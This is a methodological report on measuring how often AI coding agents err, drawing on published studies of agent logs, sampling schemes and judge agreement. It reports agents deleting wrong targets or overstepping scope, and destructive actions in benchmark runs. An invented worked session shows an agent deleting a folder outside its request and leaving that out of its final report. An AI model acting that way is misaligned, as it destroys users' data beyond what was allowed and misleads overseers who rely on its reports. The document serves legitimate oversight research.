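Programs compute seven of these by comparing files, and a language model judges the other four from the log. The file comparisons take little compute and are repeatable, but they miss a deletion if the agent restores the file before finishing. Each measure is a yes or no for the whole run, so one stray file counts the same as ten. The reading measure needs a list of the files that the agent should have inspected, which nobody writes for ordinary work.

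Trivial events can also obscure serious ones in such a scheme. When Do and colleagues asked Claude Code to run or test a function, it left unrequested files behind in 79% of runs but failed the task in only 0.5%. Most operators would mind a leftover test script much less than a deleted file, but a total that included both would mainly reflect the scripts.

An action can also be wrong in its target or its scope. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, record these errors separately in a benchmark of 69 kinds of software maintenance task, such as deleting an old branch of a program's code. An agent makes a target error if it deletes someone else's branch, and a scope error if it deletes the right branch with a broader or more destructive command than the job needs. It can avoid the first by asking which branch the user means, and the second by using a narrower command.

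Their results also show why the threat field is worth filling in. In runs where the agent acted, it acted on a wrong target 9.6% of the time when the instruction named a unique target, and 75.1% of the time when the reference was of the vaguest kind, such as "the old one". An operator that recorded only the errors could mistake a change in how users write requests for a change in the agent.

Ji and colleagues also classify runs in which the agent asks a question, refuses, or stops after an analysis or plan instead of acting. Their main result is that agents overstepped in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted. By that measure, Claude Code, running the Haiku 4.5 model, and DeepSeek-v4, running in a program called OpenCode, both overstepped about 56% of the time. But DeepSeek-v4 acted much more often, so it overstepped in 46.3% of all runs, compared with 27.0% for Claude Code. A codebook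 with no entry for sessions in which the agent stopped to ask would miss this difference.

Neither benchmark measures how serious an error is. Rabanser and colleagues use a model to score each error in context from 0 to 10. Their scale places wrong output at 1.5 to 3, exposure of personal data at 6 to 8, and destructive operations or data loss at 8.5 to 10, though an operation on test data scores lower. They then convert the scores to three weights: 0.25 for scores from 1.5 to 5.5, 0.5 for scores up to 8, and 1 for anything higher. Only the worst error in a task counts, so a task with one serious error and nine minor ones gets the same weight as one with only the serious error.

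Their list of error types also includes timeouts and rate limits (caps on how many requests a service accepts). These are often threats rather than errors, because an agent doesn't usually make a server slow. A reviewer who copied the list unchanged would count outages in other people's services as agent errors.

| Classification | What it captures well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Misread requests, broken constraints, false reports | Errors to which no user objected |
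| Do and colleagues | Unneeded changes to code, files and systems | Deletions that the agent reversed before finishing |
| Ji and colleagues | Wrong targets, excessive scope, questions in place of action | Seriousness, and safe solutions that the researchers did not foresee |
| Rabanser and colleagues | Seriousness in context | The number of errors in a task |

An operator can combine these approaches by using the seven symptoms for the error field, noting the target and scope of every action that changes something, and adding a severity score beside the reversibility field. The file comparisons work best as an automatic check on the reviewers, if the operator keeps copies of the files from before and after each session.

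### Choices that change the count

The number of errors counted depends heavily on whether the definition requires a user to object. Tang and colleagues rejected 13,778 candidate breakdowns, about 39% of them because the developer had not objected or corrected the agent. Including those would raise the total by a third, from 16,118 to roughly 21,500. Not all of them would be real errors, because the model that proposed them sometimes flagged an agent for departing from a standard of good practice that the model itself had supplied. When the researchers checked 30 of the cases that got through under the shortened instructions, 27 were false positives, at least by a definition that requires an objection.

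Objections are a poor criterion for a base rate, because an agent that works overnight with nobody watching would appear to make almost no errors. A better rule is to count an error whether or not anyone objected, but to require the reviewer to cite the instruction or rule the agent broke, or the fact it got wrong. This excludes differences of taste, as well as complaints from users who changed their minds after the agent had followed their original request.

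Blocked actions raise a similar problem. Suppose that in 1,000 sessions agents try to delete 12 folders that their instructions put off limits, and the server's access controls stop nine of the attempts. A reviewer would find three errors by counting completed deletions, or 12 by counting attempts. If the operator removed the access controls, the count of completed deletions would rise to 12 even though the agents hadn't changed. Rabanser and colleagues tell their judge not to flag code that a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted access, blocked before it ran. This makes sense for measuring harm, but an error rate should include the attempt, recorded with "blocked" in the response field and no unsafe state.

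An attempt that is refused is an error only if the instructions or rules available to the agent already excluded the action. Otherwise, the agent may learn where the limit is only from the refusal. The same test applies to a permission prompt that the user declines, because the user may have had second thoughts about a reasonable request.

Five identical commands in a row could count as anywhere from zero to five errors, depending on why the agent repeated the command and how errors are counted. If a service is briefly unavailable and the fifth attempt succeeds, the agent has handled a threat and made no error. If the command contains a misspelt folder name and the agent sends it five times unchanged, counting by tool call gives five errors. Tang and colleagues would record at most one breakdown, because they treat breakdowns as distinct only if the constraint, the defect or the developer's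 correction differs. Do and colleagues would mark the run once for wasting resources.

When a single mistake leads an agent to make five attempts, the most informative entry is one error with a note of the five attempts. A new error begins when the agent tries something different that is also wrong, or repeats the action after the user has objected. The login case therefore contains at least two errors, because after the developer complained about the first loss, the agent prepared another change that would have deleted the database. A single wrong decision with several targets also counts as one error. An agent can delete five folders with one command or with five, and the error count should be the same either way. The number of folders should be recorded in the description of the resulting state.

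Some actions are dangerous even though the user asked for them, such as deleting an old release from a live server. An agent that does exactly this, and follows every rule about how to do it, has made no error, so the action counts only towards exposure. In the benchmark of Ji and colleagues, when the instruction placed the work on a shared or production system, agents acted in 64% of runs and overstepped in about 36%. In about 28%, they did the right thing and nothing more. Treating every risky act as an error would raise the error rate from about 36% to 64%.

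An authorised action can still be an error. If a rule requires a backup before a deletion, skipping the backup is an error no matter who ordered the deletion. The agent also errs if it goes ahead without comment when the log shows that the user is mistaken, for example because a supposedly unused server is still receiving traffic. Approval through a permission prompt is even weaker evidence that the agent acted correctly. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of these prompts, so many users may approve without reading closely. A command aimed at the wrong folder is still the agent's error if the user approves it.

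### A session coded line by line

In this invented session, a user asks an agent to free at least 20 GB on a test server by deleting build folders more than 30 days old. These folders hold compiled versions of a program. The operator's standing rules require the agent to look inside a folder before deleting it and to list every deletion in its final message.

Two reviewers code the log. The first uses a strict codebook, which defines an error as a completed action that left the server in a state the user had not asked for. The second uses a looser codebook based on the rules above, so blocked attempts, skipped checks and incomplete reports also count, but repeats do not.

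| Step | What the agent does | Coding | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks the disk and finds that system logs take up the most space | No event | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Lists the builds folder and finds nine dated folders and one named "build-archive" | Threat: despite its name, "build-archive" holds the team's test data | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Tries to delete the system logs, but the server refuses | Error: outside the request, blocked | 0 | 1 |
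| 4 | Sends the same command and gets the same refusal | Second attempt at the same error | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | Deletes "build-archive" without looking inside | Two errors: a skipped check and a deletion outside the request. An unsafe state begins | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | Opens the settings of the team's tests and sees that they need the deleted folder | The agent notices its error | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | Finds last night's backup | Response | 0 | 0 |
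| 8 | Restores "build-archive" from the backup | Response. The unsafe state ends, as far as the log shows | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | Looks inside the nine dated folders and confirms their age and contents | Required check, done correctly | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | Deletes the nine folders and frees 24 GB | Authorised deletion: exposure, no error | 0 | 0 |
| Final message | Reports 24 GB freed by deleting old builds, without mentioning "build-archive" | Error: incomplete report | 0 | 1 |
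| **Total** | | | **1** | **4** |

The strict reviewer finds one error and the loose reviewer finds four. Both find one unsafe state, which lasted from step 5 to step 8. The loose reviewer would find five errors if they counted the repeated command separately, and three without the rule about looking inside folders.

The final message is the hardest entry to classify. Everything in it is true, and the omission is clearly an error only because of the operator's reporting rule. Tang and colleagues define inaccurate self-reporting as claiming success that did not happen, reporting actions the agent did not take, or overstating how much it covered. None of these quite fits. The omission could matter more than the blocked command. If a colleague changed the test data that morning, the copy restored from the night before lacks those changes, and the user has no reason to check. The outcome field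 for the deletion should therefore be "unclear", even though the agent recovered the folder.

The published methods would also give different results for this session. Tang and colleagues would count nothing unless the user noticed the deletion and complained about it in the log. Do and colleagues' file-deletion measure would give zero because the folder is back in place at the end. Ji and colleagues check command logs as well as the final files, so they would probably mark the run as an overstep, but only once. Rabanser and colleagues would score the worst violation, probably as low severity, because their judge lowers severity for test data and takes recovery into account.

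An operator that keeps only the total can't later work out what the count would be under a different codebook. If it keeps the full records, with blocked attempts, repeats and omissions marked, anyone can recount the events without reading the logs again.

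## Choosing the logs, the unit and the sample

Reviewers can apply a codebook only if the logs contain the evidence its definitions require. Of the candidate breakdowns that Tang and colleagues rejected, 58% were rejected because the log lacked necessary information. In 36% of all rejections, the model had flagged the agent for never doing something, but the agent could have done it through tool calls or file edits missing from the log. In another 13%, the session ended before the agent could finish, and in 9% the claim depended on missing facts about the project. Some of these roughly 8,000 cases were probably real errors, and fuller logs would have settled many of them.

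### What a log must contain

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists the records that developers should keep in case an agent causes harm. An audit of ordinary sessions needs most of the same records.

| What the log should record | What a reviewer can't see without it |
|---|---|
| User messages and standing instructions | Broken constraints and actions outside the request |
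| Tool arguments, such as the path in a deletion command | Actions on the wrong target or with too wide a scope |
| Tool results, including error messages | Ignored warnings, refused attempts and false claims of success |
| Permissions and approvals | Access the agent did not need, and actions nobody approved |
| Model and software versions | Changes in the error rate after an update |
| The state of files and systems before and after | Side effects of commands, and the contents of deleted files |
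| The model's reasoning, where available | Signs that the agent broke a rule deliberately or suspected a test |

The software around the model, often called a scaffold, assembles the model's input and carries out its tool calls. Ezell and colleagues give the example of an agent that fails to fix a bug because it doesn't see all the error messages in the terminal. A reviewer who read only the terminal log might think the agent had ignored the messages. With a log of the model's input, the reviewer could see that the model never received them and would record a threat. Ezell and colleagues recommend storing the inputs and outputs of each component for reasons like this.

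Instructions can be hard to collect because they may come from the user, the operator, the scaffold and the model provider. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) says that missing instructions or outcomes often prevent a successful analysis. A reviewer can count deletions from the tool calls alone, but needs every instruction that applied at the time to judge whether a deletion broke a rule. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a work on reporting AI security incidents, says the log must also record where outside data came from. Otherwise, a reviewer could mistake text from a web page for a request from the user.

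Many public logs lack version information. Tang and colleagues could not compare models because most of their sessions came from SpecStory, a tool that exports chat histories without naming the model. For 8,631 of the 12,231 editor sessions, the exports didn't name the agent either.

Comparing files from before and after a session reveals changes that the tool calls don't show, but not always who made them or why. Do and colleagues found that running code could alter text files by accident, so they inspected those cases by hand. Changes are even harder to trace in real projects, where people and agents work on the same files. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from public projects whose developers used Entire.io, a tool that saves agents' sessions alongside commits, the code changes that developers add to a project's history. Even with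 that link, they could match sessions unambiguously to lines of committed code in only 48% of cases. The state also includes more than files. For an agent that shops online, Ezell and colleagues would record the shopping cart's contents before, during and after the agent used it.

An agent may also start other agents, called sub-agents, to do part of a task. This happened in 48% of the Claude Code sessions in SWE-chat. If the sub-agent's log is missing, the reviewer sees the request and the answer but none of the actions in between. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) notes that analysts may have to combine logs when one agent is in effect a continuation of another.

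Reviewers should also receive the log uncut. Before a model searched the sessions for breakdowns, Tang and colleagues cut long agent turns to 5,000 characters in short sessions and to as few as 500 in very long ones. They repeated the search on 30 uncut sessions, found an 82% overlap between the two sets of breakdowns, and concluded that the cuts rarely mattered. But they were looking only for errors that a developer objected to, and they never cut the developer's messages. An audit of unnoticed errors could lose much more, because the only evidence may be in the middle of a long agent turn.

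### Choosing the denominator

The same errors can give very different rates depending on the unit. Tang and colleagues report 0.132 breakdowns per user turn in the editor and 0.051 from the command line, which makes the editor's rate 2.6 times higher. But command-line sessions are longer, with a median of 5 turns against 3 in the editor and a 95th percentile of 59 against 25. The published shares of each error type imply that about 65% of all breakdowns came from editor sessions. That gives about 0.85 breakdowns per editor session and 0.68 per command-line session, so the editor's rate per session is only about 25% higher.

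Neither comparison shows that agents work better from the command line. Developers tend to delegate broader tasks there, so one turn can contain much more work, and a rate per tool call might favour the command line even more. But a developer who delegates a long task has fewer chances to object, which would lower the count. The two groups of sessions also involved different agents and tasks.

| Unit | Best suited to | Main distortion |
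|---|---|---|
| Tool call | Single actions, such as irreversible commands | An agent that splits its work into more calls seems to err less |
| Turn | Interactive work | A turn can last a few seconds or nearly an hour |
| Session | Whole tasks, and unsafe states that span several turns | Longer sessions leave more room for error |
| Hour | Agents that run continuously | A faster model fits more work into an hour |
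| Opportunity | One kind of error, such as skipping a required check | Reviewers may overlook opportunities that the agent handled correctly |

The totals that Baumann and colleagues report work out to about 13 user messages and 110 tool calls per session, so one error per ten sessions in their data is the same as one per 130 user messages or one per 1,100 tool calls. It isn't safe to use these averages to convert another operator's rate, because an agent that answers customers' emails may need only a few tool calls per session.

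Hours, which aviation uses, are an unreliable unit for agents because an agent's speed can change overnight. Anthropic offers a mode in which one of its models produces output 2.5 times faster. With that mode on, errors per hour of running time could more than double even if the agent handled every task as before. Sub-agents working in parallel have a similar effect. The operator also has to decide whether the clock runs while the agent waits for the user.

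A rate per opportunity divides the errors by the occasions on which the agent could have made them. Suppose an agent deletes 200 folders in 1,000 sessions and skips the required check 20 times. The next month it deletes 400 folders in 1,000 sessions and skips the check 40 times. The rate per session has doubled from 2 to 4 per 100, but the rate per opportunity is still 10%. The errors doubled because the agent deleted more folders, either because its tasks required it or because it made unnecessary deletions. Unnecessary deletions would improve the rate per opportunity if the agent checked each folder first, even though they create more occasions for error.

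Opportunities for a deletion error are easy to find because deletions use recognisable commands. Opportunities for an error such as failing to ask about an ambiguous request are much harder to find, because reviewers must first agree on which requests were ambiguous. A sensible default is to report the main rate per session, since reviewers need to read whole sessions anyway, and to report a rate per opportunity for a few errors that could do serious harm. If the operator also stores the number of turns, tool calls and running hours for each session, others can recalculate the rate in the unit they need.

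### Breadth and depth in Anthropic's data

The choice of unit also depends on which records an operator can link. Anthropic had two sources for its February 2026 study. One was its public API, through which other companies' software uses its models. The API covered thousands of customers, but Anthropic had no reliable way to link their requests into sessions, so it analysed individual tool calls. Claude could use the conversation up to each call as context, but Anthropic could not reconstruct how the calls combined into longer sequences. Researchers can therefore use this source to measure how often agents attempt irreversible actions, but not to determine whether an agent noticed a mistake and repaired it later.

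The other source was Claude Code, where Anthropic could follow work from start to finish, including interruptions and corrections. But Claude Code is a single product that people use overwhelmingly for programming, and programming accounts for only about half of the tool calls on the API. An error rate from Claude Code may not apply to agents that issue refunds or retrieve medical records.

Sampling individual tool calls also over-represents agents that make many of them. Suppose an operator runs 1,000 programming sessions with 200 calls each and 1,000 customer-service sessions with two calls each. About 99% of randomly chosen calls would come from programming, although it makes up half the sessions. An analyst could correct for this by giving each call a weight of one divided by the number of calls in its session. This isn't possible with Anthropic's API data, which don't link calls to sessions.

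An operator with both kinds of data can use the broad source to find where irreversible actions are common, then ask the customers involved for whole sessions. Even those logs may be incomplete because, as Anthropic points out, an agent that seems to act alone may have its work reviewed later by a person in the customer's own system.

### Sessions missing from the data

Public datasets let outsiders read whole sessions, but only from developers who agreed to publish them. Baumann and colleagues warn that their contributors are early adopters of a new tool and that the data exclude companies' private code. About 16% of the sessions come from Entire.io's own project. Tang and colleagues' results are not an independent check, because their data include 5,785 sessions from an earlier release of the same collection.

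SWE-chat also omits some of the worst sessions, because a session never reaches the public record if the developer abandons the agent's work entirely. Baumann and colleagues calculate how much this could lower their mean success rating, which was 73.2 on a scale from 0 to 100, with ratings assigned by a model. If a share *a* of all sessions had been abandoned and each deserved a zero, the true mean would be 73.2 × (1 − *a*). That is 65.9 for 10% abandoned, 58.6 for 20% and 51.2 for 30%. Zero is a harsh score, since a developer can discard the code and still learn something useful from the session. But the actual share of abandoned sessions is unknown and could be higher than 30%.

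The same reasoning sets limits on an error rate. Suppose reviewers find errors in 10% of the sessions they can see, but 20% of all sessions are missing. The true share of sessions with errors is 8% if none of the missing sessions contained an error and 28% if all of them did. Reviewers could narrow this range by recovering even a small random sample of the missing sessions, but not by reading thousands more of the available ones.

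A growing dataset can also change for reasons that have little to do with the agents. Between its April and September 2026 releases, SWE-chat grew from 205 to 707 projects, and Claude Code's share of the sessions fell from 85% to 69%. The proportion of agent-written code that was committed rose from 44.3% to 59.4%. Newer models may have written better code, but the change in contributors and agents could account for much of the rise.

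Selection may also explain differences between studies of the same product. The median Claude Code turn lasts about 20 seconds in SWE-chat, compared with the 45 seconds that Anthropic reported. The company that runs a product can draw on a much wider group of users. Anthropic has analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, an average of fewer than two each.

### Privacy and retention

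A company that stores sessions may still be unable to let anyone read them. In Anthropic's February study, privacy rules prevented staff from inspecting the underlying data. The system also excluded any group of similar calls that was too small or came from too few customers. These rules protect customers but also hide rare uses, where unfamiliar errors may be most likely. Anthropic checked Claude's classifications against internal data where it could, a weaker check than having a person read a sample of the sessions.

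Redaction lets people read logs, but it can remove evidence. Baumann and colleagues strip out names, email addresses, phone numbers, and credentials such as access keys and database addresses. In the earlier example of the online shop, a reviewer with a redacted log could not tell whether the agent had connected to the live database or the test one. The operator could avoid this by replacing each address with a consistent label, such as "live database A". Kirgis and colleagues suggest giving independent evaluators controlled access to material that nobody can safely redact.

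Logs may also disappear before anyone samples them. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers agreements under which they normally stored nothing. An audit would have to sample the logs within that period and report how much work took place under such agreements.

Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs for longer where incidents are more likely or could be more severe, such as when an agent can make purchases from a user's account. This would help investigators, but it would distort an audit of older sessions because the surviving logs would overrepresent risky work. An operator can avoid the problem by also keeping a small random sample of all sessions for the longer period. *Visibility into AI Agents* gives another reason to keep some logs for a long time: some effects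 of an agent's actions are delayed.

### Drawing the sample

A simple random sample gives every session in the period the same chance of selection. The operator should draw it from a list that includes sessions that crashed or that the user stopped. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) advises removing incomplete runs when preparing logs. This makes sense for many benchmark analyses, but it could bias a base rate. Baumann and colleagues read the 50 lowest-rated sessions in their data and found that one of the most common patterns was a user interrupting the agent and ending the session before it had produced anything useful.

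Dubois and colleagues also suggest reading only the beginning and end of some logs to cover more of them. This is a quick way to learn about the data, but it doesn't work for counting. In the session on the test server, someone reading this way would have missed the deletion and recovery of "build-archive", which the agent left out of its final message.

A random sample is mostly routine work. Stratified sampling divides the sessions into groups and draws a random sample from each, so that reviewers see enough of the small but important groups. Dubois and colleagues recommend sampling logs of different lengths and oversampling rare categories that matter. The analyst must then weight the results to correct for the oversampling and get an unbiased rate. The table shows a made-up example of a month in which reviewers have time for 1,000 sessions.

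| Group | All sessions | Sessions read | With an unsafe state | Weight of each session | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No access to live systems | 95,000 | 500 | 2 | 190 | 380 |
| Access to live systems | 5,000 | 500 | 30 | 10 | 300 |
| **All** | **100,000** | **1,000** | **32** | | **680** |

Reviewers found an unsafe state in 3.2% of the sessions they read, but the estimate for all sessions is 680 in 100,000, or 0.68%. Each session from the first group counts as 190 in the estimate because reviewers read one in 190 sessions in that group. A simple random sample would also give an unbiased estimate, but it would include only about 50 sessions with access to live systems, too few to learn much about them.

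Risk-weighted sampling gives each session its own chance of selection, which might depend on the number of deletions or failed commands in its log. If a session contains *y* events and has a chance π of selection, it adds *y*/π to the estimated total when selected and nothing otherwise. On average it adds π × *y*/π = *y*, its true number of events. Dividing the estimated total by the total number of sessions gives an unbiased estimate of the rate per session, and dividing by the total number of turns gives the rate per turn.

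This works only if the operator sets the chances of selection before anyone reads the sessions and gives every session a chance above zero. If reviewers read only the sessions a rule has flagged, no weighting can account for errors in the rest. Very small chances also make the estimate unstable, because one event in a session with a 1-in-1,000 chance adds 1,000 to the estimated total. Even in the table, a third event in the first group would have raised the rate from 0.68% to 0.87%. The result therefore needs a confidence interval, which should also reflect that sessions from the same project tend to have similar problems.

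### The chance of seeing a rare event

If a state occurs in a proportion *p* of sessions, the chance that *n* randomly chosen sessions include it at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a state that occurs in one session in 1,000, a sample of 500 has a 39% chance of including it. An audit of that size would probably miss the state, so finding no cases would not show that it never occurs. A sample of 1,000 raises the chance to 63%, and it takes about 3,000 to reach 95%.

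As a rule of thumb, the sample needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one case of a state is three divided by the state's rate, so a state that occurs in one session in 10,000 needs about 30,000 sessions. This assumes that reviewers recognise the state whenever they see it. If they miss three cases in ten, the sample needed for a state that occurs in one session in 1,000 grows from about 3,000 sessions to about 4,300.

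Stratification can greatly reduce the number of sessions reviewers need to read. Suppose the one-in-1,000 state arises only in the 5% of sessions with access to live systems. It then occurs in one in 50 of those sessions, and reading about 150 of them gives a 95% chance of seeing it. Reviewers should still read some of the other sessions, because the operator may be wrong about where the state can arise.

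## Finding the events in the logs

An operator can find the errors in its sample using fixed rules, model judges or human reviewers. These methods differ enormously in cost. Each also misses events that another would catch, so the choice of method can change the measured rate as much as the definition of an error does.

### Rules, judges and reviewers

A fixed rule is a short program that searches logs for a set pattern, such as a deletion command or the message "permission denied". It takes very little computing power, gives the same answer every time and can cover every session the operator stores. Rules work best on evidence that other software produces in a standard form. Baumann and colleagues ran Semgrep, a program that scans code for known security flaws, on the files before and after each commit, which let them find flaws that no developer had complained about.

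Rules do badly when agents can express the same thing in many ways. Dubois and colleagues looked for refusals in a set of cybersecurity tests by searching the agents' messages for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few cases, but reading the logs showed that the wording of refusals varied, especially across model generations. A model update could therefore change the number of hits even if agents refused just as often.

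A model judge reads the log and answers a written question about it. Dubois and colleagues replaced their keyword search with a judge to detect whether the agent had refused. The judge scored 0.998 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both false alarms and misses, but refusals are fairly easy to recognise, and one researcher supplied all the reference labels.

Judges also make mistakes that rules don't. Dubois and colleagues report that a judge sometimes starts doing the task in the log instead of grading it, or claims that the log contains something it doesn't. Judges can overlook material in the middle of a long log. Some favour output from models similar to themselves, which is a problem if a company's model grades the company's own agents. Requiring the judge to cite the relevant lines reduces false claims. Splitting a long log makes it easier to read, but may separate a deletion from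 the instruction that prohibited it.

Human review is the most expensive way to detect events. If a session takes half an hour to read, 1,000 sessions take 500 hours, or about three months of one person's full-time work. Reviewers can recognise kinds of error that nobody anticipated, but they disagree with each other. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026), two annotators marked the first mistake in each of 2,518 benchmark runs, and a third settled disputes. For part of that work, the annotators also saw a model's suggestions, with an instruction to verify every step independently. Dubois and colleagues recommend hiding the detector's output from reviewers, because seeing a model's answer may lead them to agree with it.

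| Detector | Cost | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Almost nothing per session | Known commands, standard error messages, changes to files | Varied wording and anything that depends on context |
| Model judge | A fee for all the text it reads, sometimes several times | Broken instructions, misread requests, false reports | Details in long logs, and facts outside the log |
| Human reviewer | Minutes to hours per session | Unfamiliar errors and borderline cases | Events lost to fatigue, and facts outside the log |

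### The trigger method

Hospitals have a similar problem, because patient records are too long for doctors to read many of them in full. In the trigger method, reviewers take a random sample of records and scan each one for signs that often accompany harm, called triggers. One trigger is a dose of naloxone, which reverses the effects of opioids, because it may mean that the staff gave a patient too much morphine. When reviewers find a trigger, they read the surrounding notes and record an event only if they judge that the treatment caused harm, since the patient may have taken the opioid at home. In the best-known version, the Institute for Healthcare Improvement's Global Trigger Tool, two reviewers separately examine each record for at most 20 minutes, and a doctor confirms the events they find.

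An operator can use simple rules to select the agent sessions that a judge or a person then reads in full. The rules can flag a command that a server refuses, a deletion outside the project's folder, a restore from a backup, a user's message containing "undo", or a log that breaks off without a final message. In the earlier example of the test server, the refused command and the restored folder would each have triggered a full reading. The reader would then have found the incomplete final message, which no simple rule would have caught.

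Dubois and colleagues recommend a similar procedure for rare behaviour. For example, to find agents that cheat by looking up answers, an operator can flag every use of the internet and have people review the flagged cases. Triggers can be crude because a false alarm takes only some time to review. The operator should still record how often each trigger finds a real event, and drop those that rarely do.

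The method's main weakness is that many triggers depend on someone noticing the problem. A doctor orders naloxone after recognising an overdose, and an agent restores a folder after discovering it was needed. This is another reason to read some sessions that no rule has flagged. If reviewers choose these sessions at random, an analyst can also use them to correct the rate for events the triggers miss.

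### How Tang and colleagues searched 20,574 sessions

Tang and colleagues used GPT-5.4 at every stage of their search and had people check samples of the results. The model read one whole session at a time, because a developer's objection in turn 8 may make sense only alongside an instruction from turn 3. For each candidate breakdown, it wrote a description, a confidence score and a set of quotations with their turn numbers. The researchers told the model to report only well-supported cases, even if that meant missing some, and then discarded candidates with low confidence scores.

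When Tang and colleagues read 100 of these records, they still found many false positives, which had two causes. In some, the model had applied a standard of good conduct that the developer had never expressed, such as that an agent should ask before editing a file. They call this "normative prior bias". In others, which they call "observational blind spots", the model's judgment depended on something that the log could not show.

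They therefore added a second pass, in which the model checked each claim against its quotations and the eight reasons for rejection. This pass kept 16,118 of 29,896 candidates (54%). Fuller logs would reduce the blind spots but wouldn't stop a model from applying its own standards, which caused 42% of the rejections. In an audit that doesn't require an objection, the second pass could instead check that each record cites the instruction, rule or fact at issue.

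Two experts then reviewed 200 records chosen at random from those the second pass had kept. Every quotation appeared word for word in the original session. The experts disagreed on six records, settled these by discussion, and concluded that 93% of the 200 were genuine breakdowns, which gives the detector's precision (95% confidence interval 89% to 96%). If that precision holds for all 16,118 detected breakdowns, about 1,100 of them are false positives.

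Precision doesn't measure missed events, so two annotators checked for them by rating 30 sessions from 0 (the search missed valid breakdowns) to 2 (it found them all). The mean was 1.77, which could mean, for instance, that the search found every breakdown in 23 sessions and only some in the other seven. The mean can't be converted into the share of breakdowns found, and it leaves out errors that no developer objected to.

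The model also labelled each breakdown, and the researchers compared its labels with those of two experts on 100 records. It was most accurate on whether the log showed a resolution (96%) and least accurate on severity (64%, with an interval from 54% to 73%). The experts also found severity hard to grade, choosing the same grade in 71% of cases before discussing them. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 agreed with each other in 68%, and differed mainly over whether a breakdown had only wasted effort or had also done easily reversible damage. This is often unclear from the conversation, because a developer who reports a broken build may not mention what it took to repair.

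As a further check, Tang and colleagues repeated the whole search on 500 sessions with Claude Opus 4.8, which found 362 valid breakdowns compared with GPT-5.4's 340. The totals are close, but the two models may not have found the same breakdowns. Under both models, less than 2% of breakdowns caused damage that was hard to reverse. That limit is loose for such rare cases, because 2% of the full set would be about 320 breakdowns, and GPT-5.4 found only eleven with damage of this kind.

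### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percent agreement is the share of cases that two reviewers label the same way. It can mislead when events are rare, because reviewers who flag almost nothing will agree on nearly every session. In the programming and terminal runs that Rahman and colleagues used to train a detector, 91% of the agents' steps were correct. A detector that never flagged anything would agree with the human labels on 91% of those steps but find no errors.

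Cohen's kappa adjusts for agreement that would occur by chance. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if the reviewers flagged sessions at random at their usual rates, then κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ). A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the made-up examples below, two reviewers read the same 1,000 sessions and disagree on 20, each flagging ten that the other does not.

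| Sessions both flag | Sessions only one flags | Sessions neither flags | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 490 | 20 | 490 | 98% | 0.96 |
| 10 | 20 | 970 | 98% | 0.49 |
| 1 | 20 | 979 | 98% | 0.08 |

In the middle row, each reviewer flags 2% of sessions. By chance, both would flag 0.04% and neither would flag 96.04%, so the expected agreement is 96.08%. The observed agreement is only slightly higher, at 98%, so kappa is (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608) = 0.49.

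Tang and colleagues report percent agreement because kappa can be low when one label is much more common than the others, even if reviewers rarely disagree. Percent agreement is reasonable for measuring how often reviewers disagree overall, but someone counting rare events needs to know whether the reviewers find the same ones. In the bottom row, the reviewers flagged 21 sessions between them but agreed on only one, and the low kappa correctly reflects this. An audit should publish all the counts so that readers can calculate whichever measure they need.

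Kappa also shows how detailed a codebook can be before its labels become unreliable. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, the human annotators had a kappa of 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on where the first one was. Two model judges then sorted the mistakes into ten families and 88 finer categories. Their kappa was 0.66 for the families but only 0.30 for the finer categories, so Rahman and colleagues draw no conclusions from individual finer categories.

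### How the choice of judge changes the rate

Rahman and colleagues also looked for unsafe actions in runs that the benchmarks had scored as solved. A keyword scan flagged candidate actions, and a judge model read the full run to decide whether each action was necessary and reversible. One judge found irreversible, destructive actions in 3 solved runs and the other in 14, or about 0.3% and 1.2% of the same roughly 1,150 solved runs. Both judges were Gemini models, so judges from different companies might disagree even more. The preprint still has unfilled placeholders, and its figures may change.

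Across all runs, solved or not, the main judge confirmed 65 unsafe actions. Rahman and colleagues report that a scan with fixed text patterns would have missed 77% of them. This seems to conflict with their description of the audit, in which a keyword scan proposed the candidates, unless the patterns were much narrower than the keywords. Either way, unsafe actions that matched no keyword may never have reached the judge, so 65 is probably too low.

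The human step labels also missed 54% of the 65 actions, partly because the study counted a step as wrong only if it led the agent away from solving its task. An agent that deleted someone's data to free disk space and then finished the task might have made no error under that definition.

In a separate test, several judges each looked for the first mistake, if any, in the same programming runs. The table uses the published results for 600 runs, of which 306 contained a mistake. Sensitivity is the share of those 306 that the judge flagged, and specificity is the share of the other 294 that it left unflagged.

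| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | Runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 45% | 412 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% | 52% | 358 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 62% | 66% | 291 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32% | 83% | 147 |

An operator that counted flags would report mistakes in 69% of runs if GPT-5.5 did the flagging and in about 25% if Claude Opus 4.6 did, when the true share was 51%. Gemini 3.0 Flash comes closest to the true share, but only because its 116 misses and 101 false alarms nearly cancel out. They would not cancel out in ordinary logs with few mistakes, because there would be many more chances for a false alarm than for a miss.

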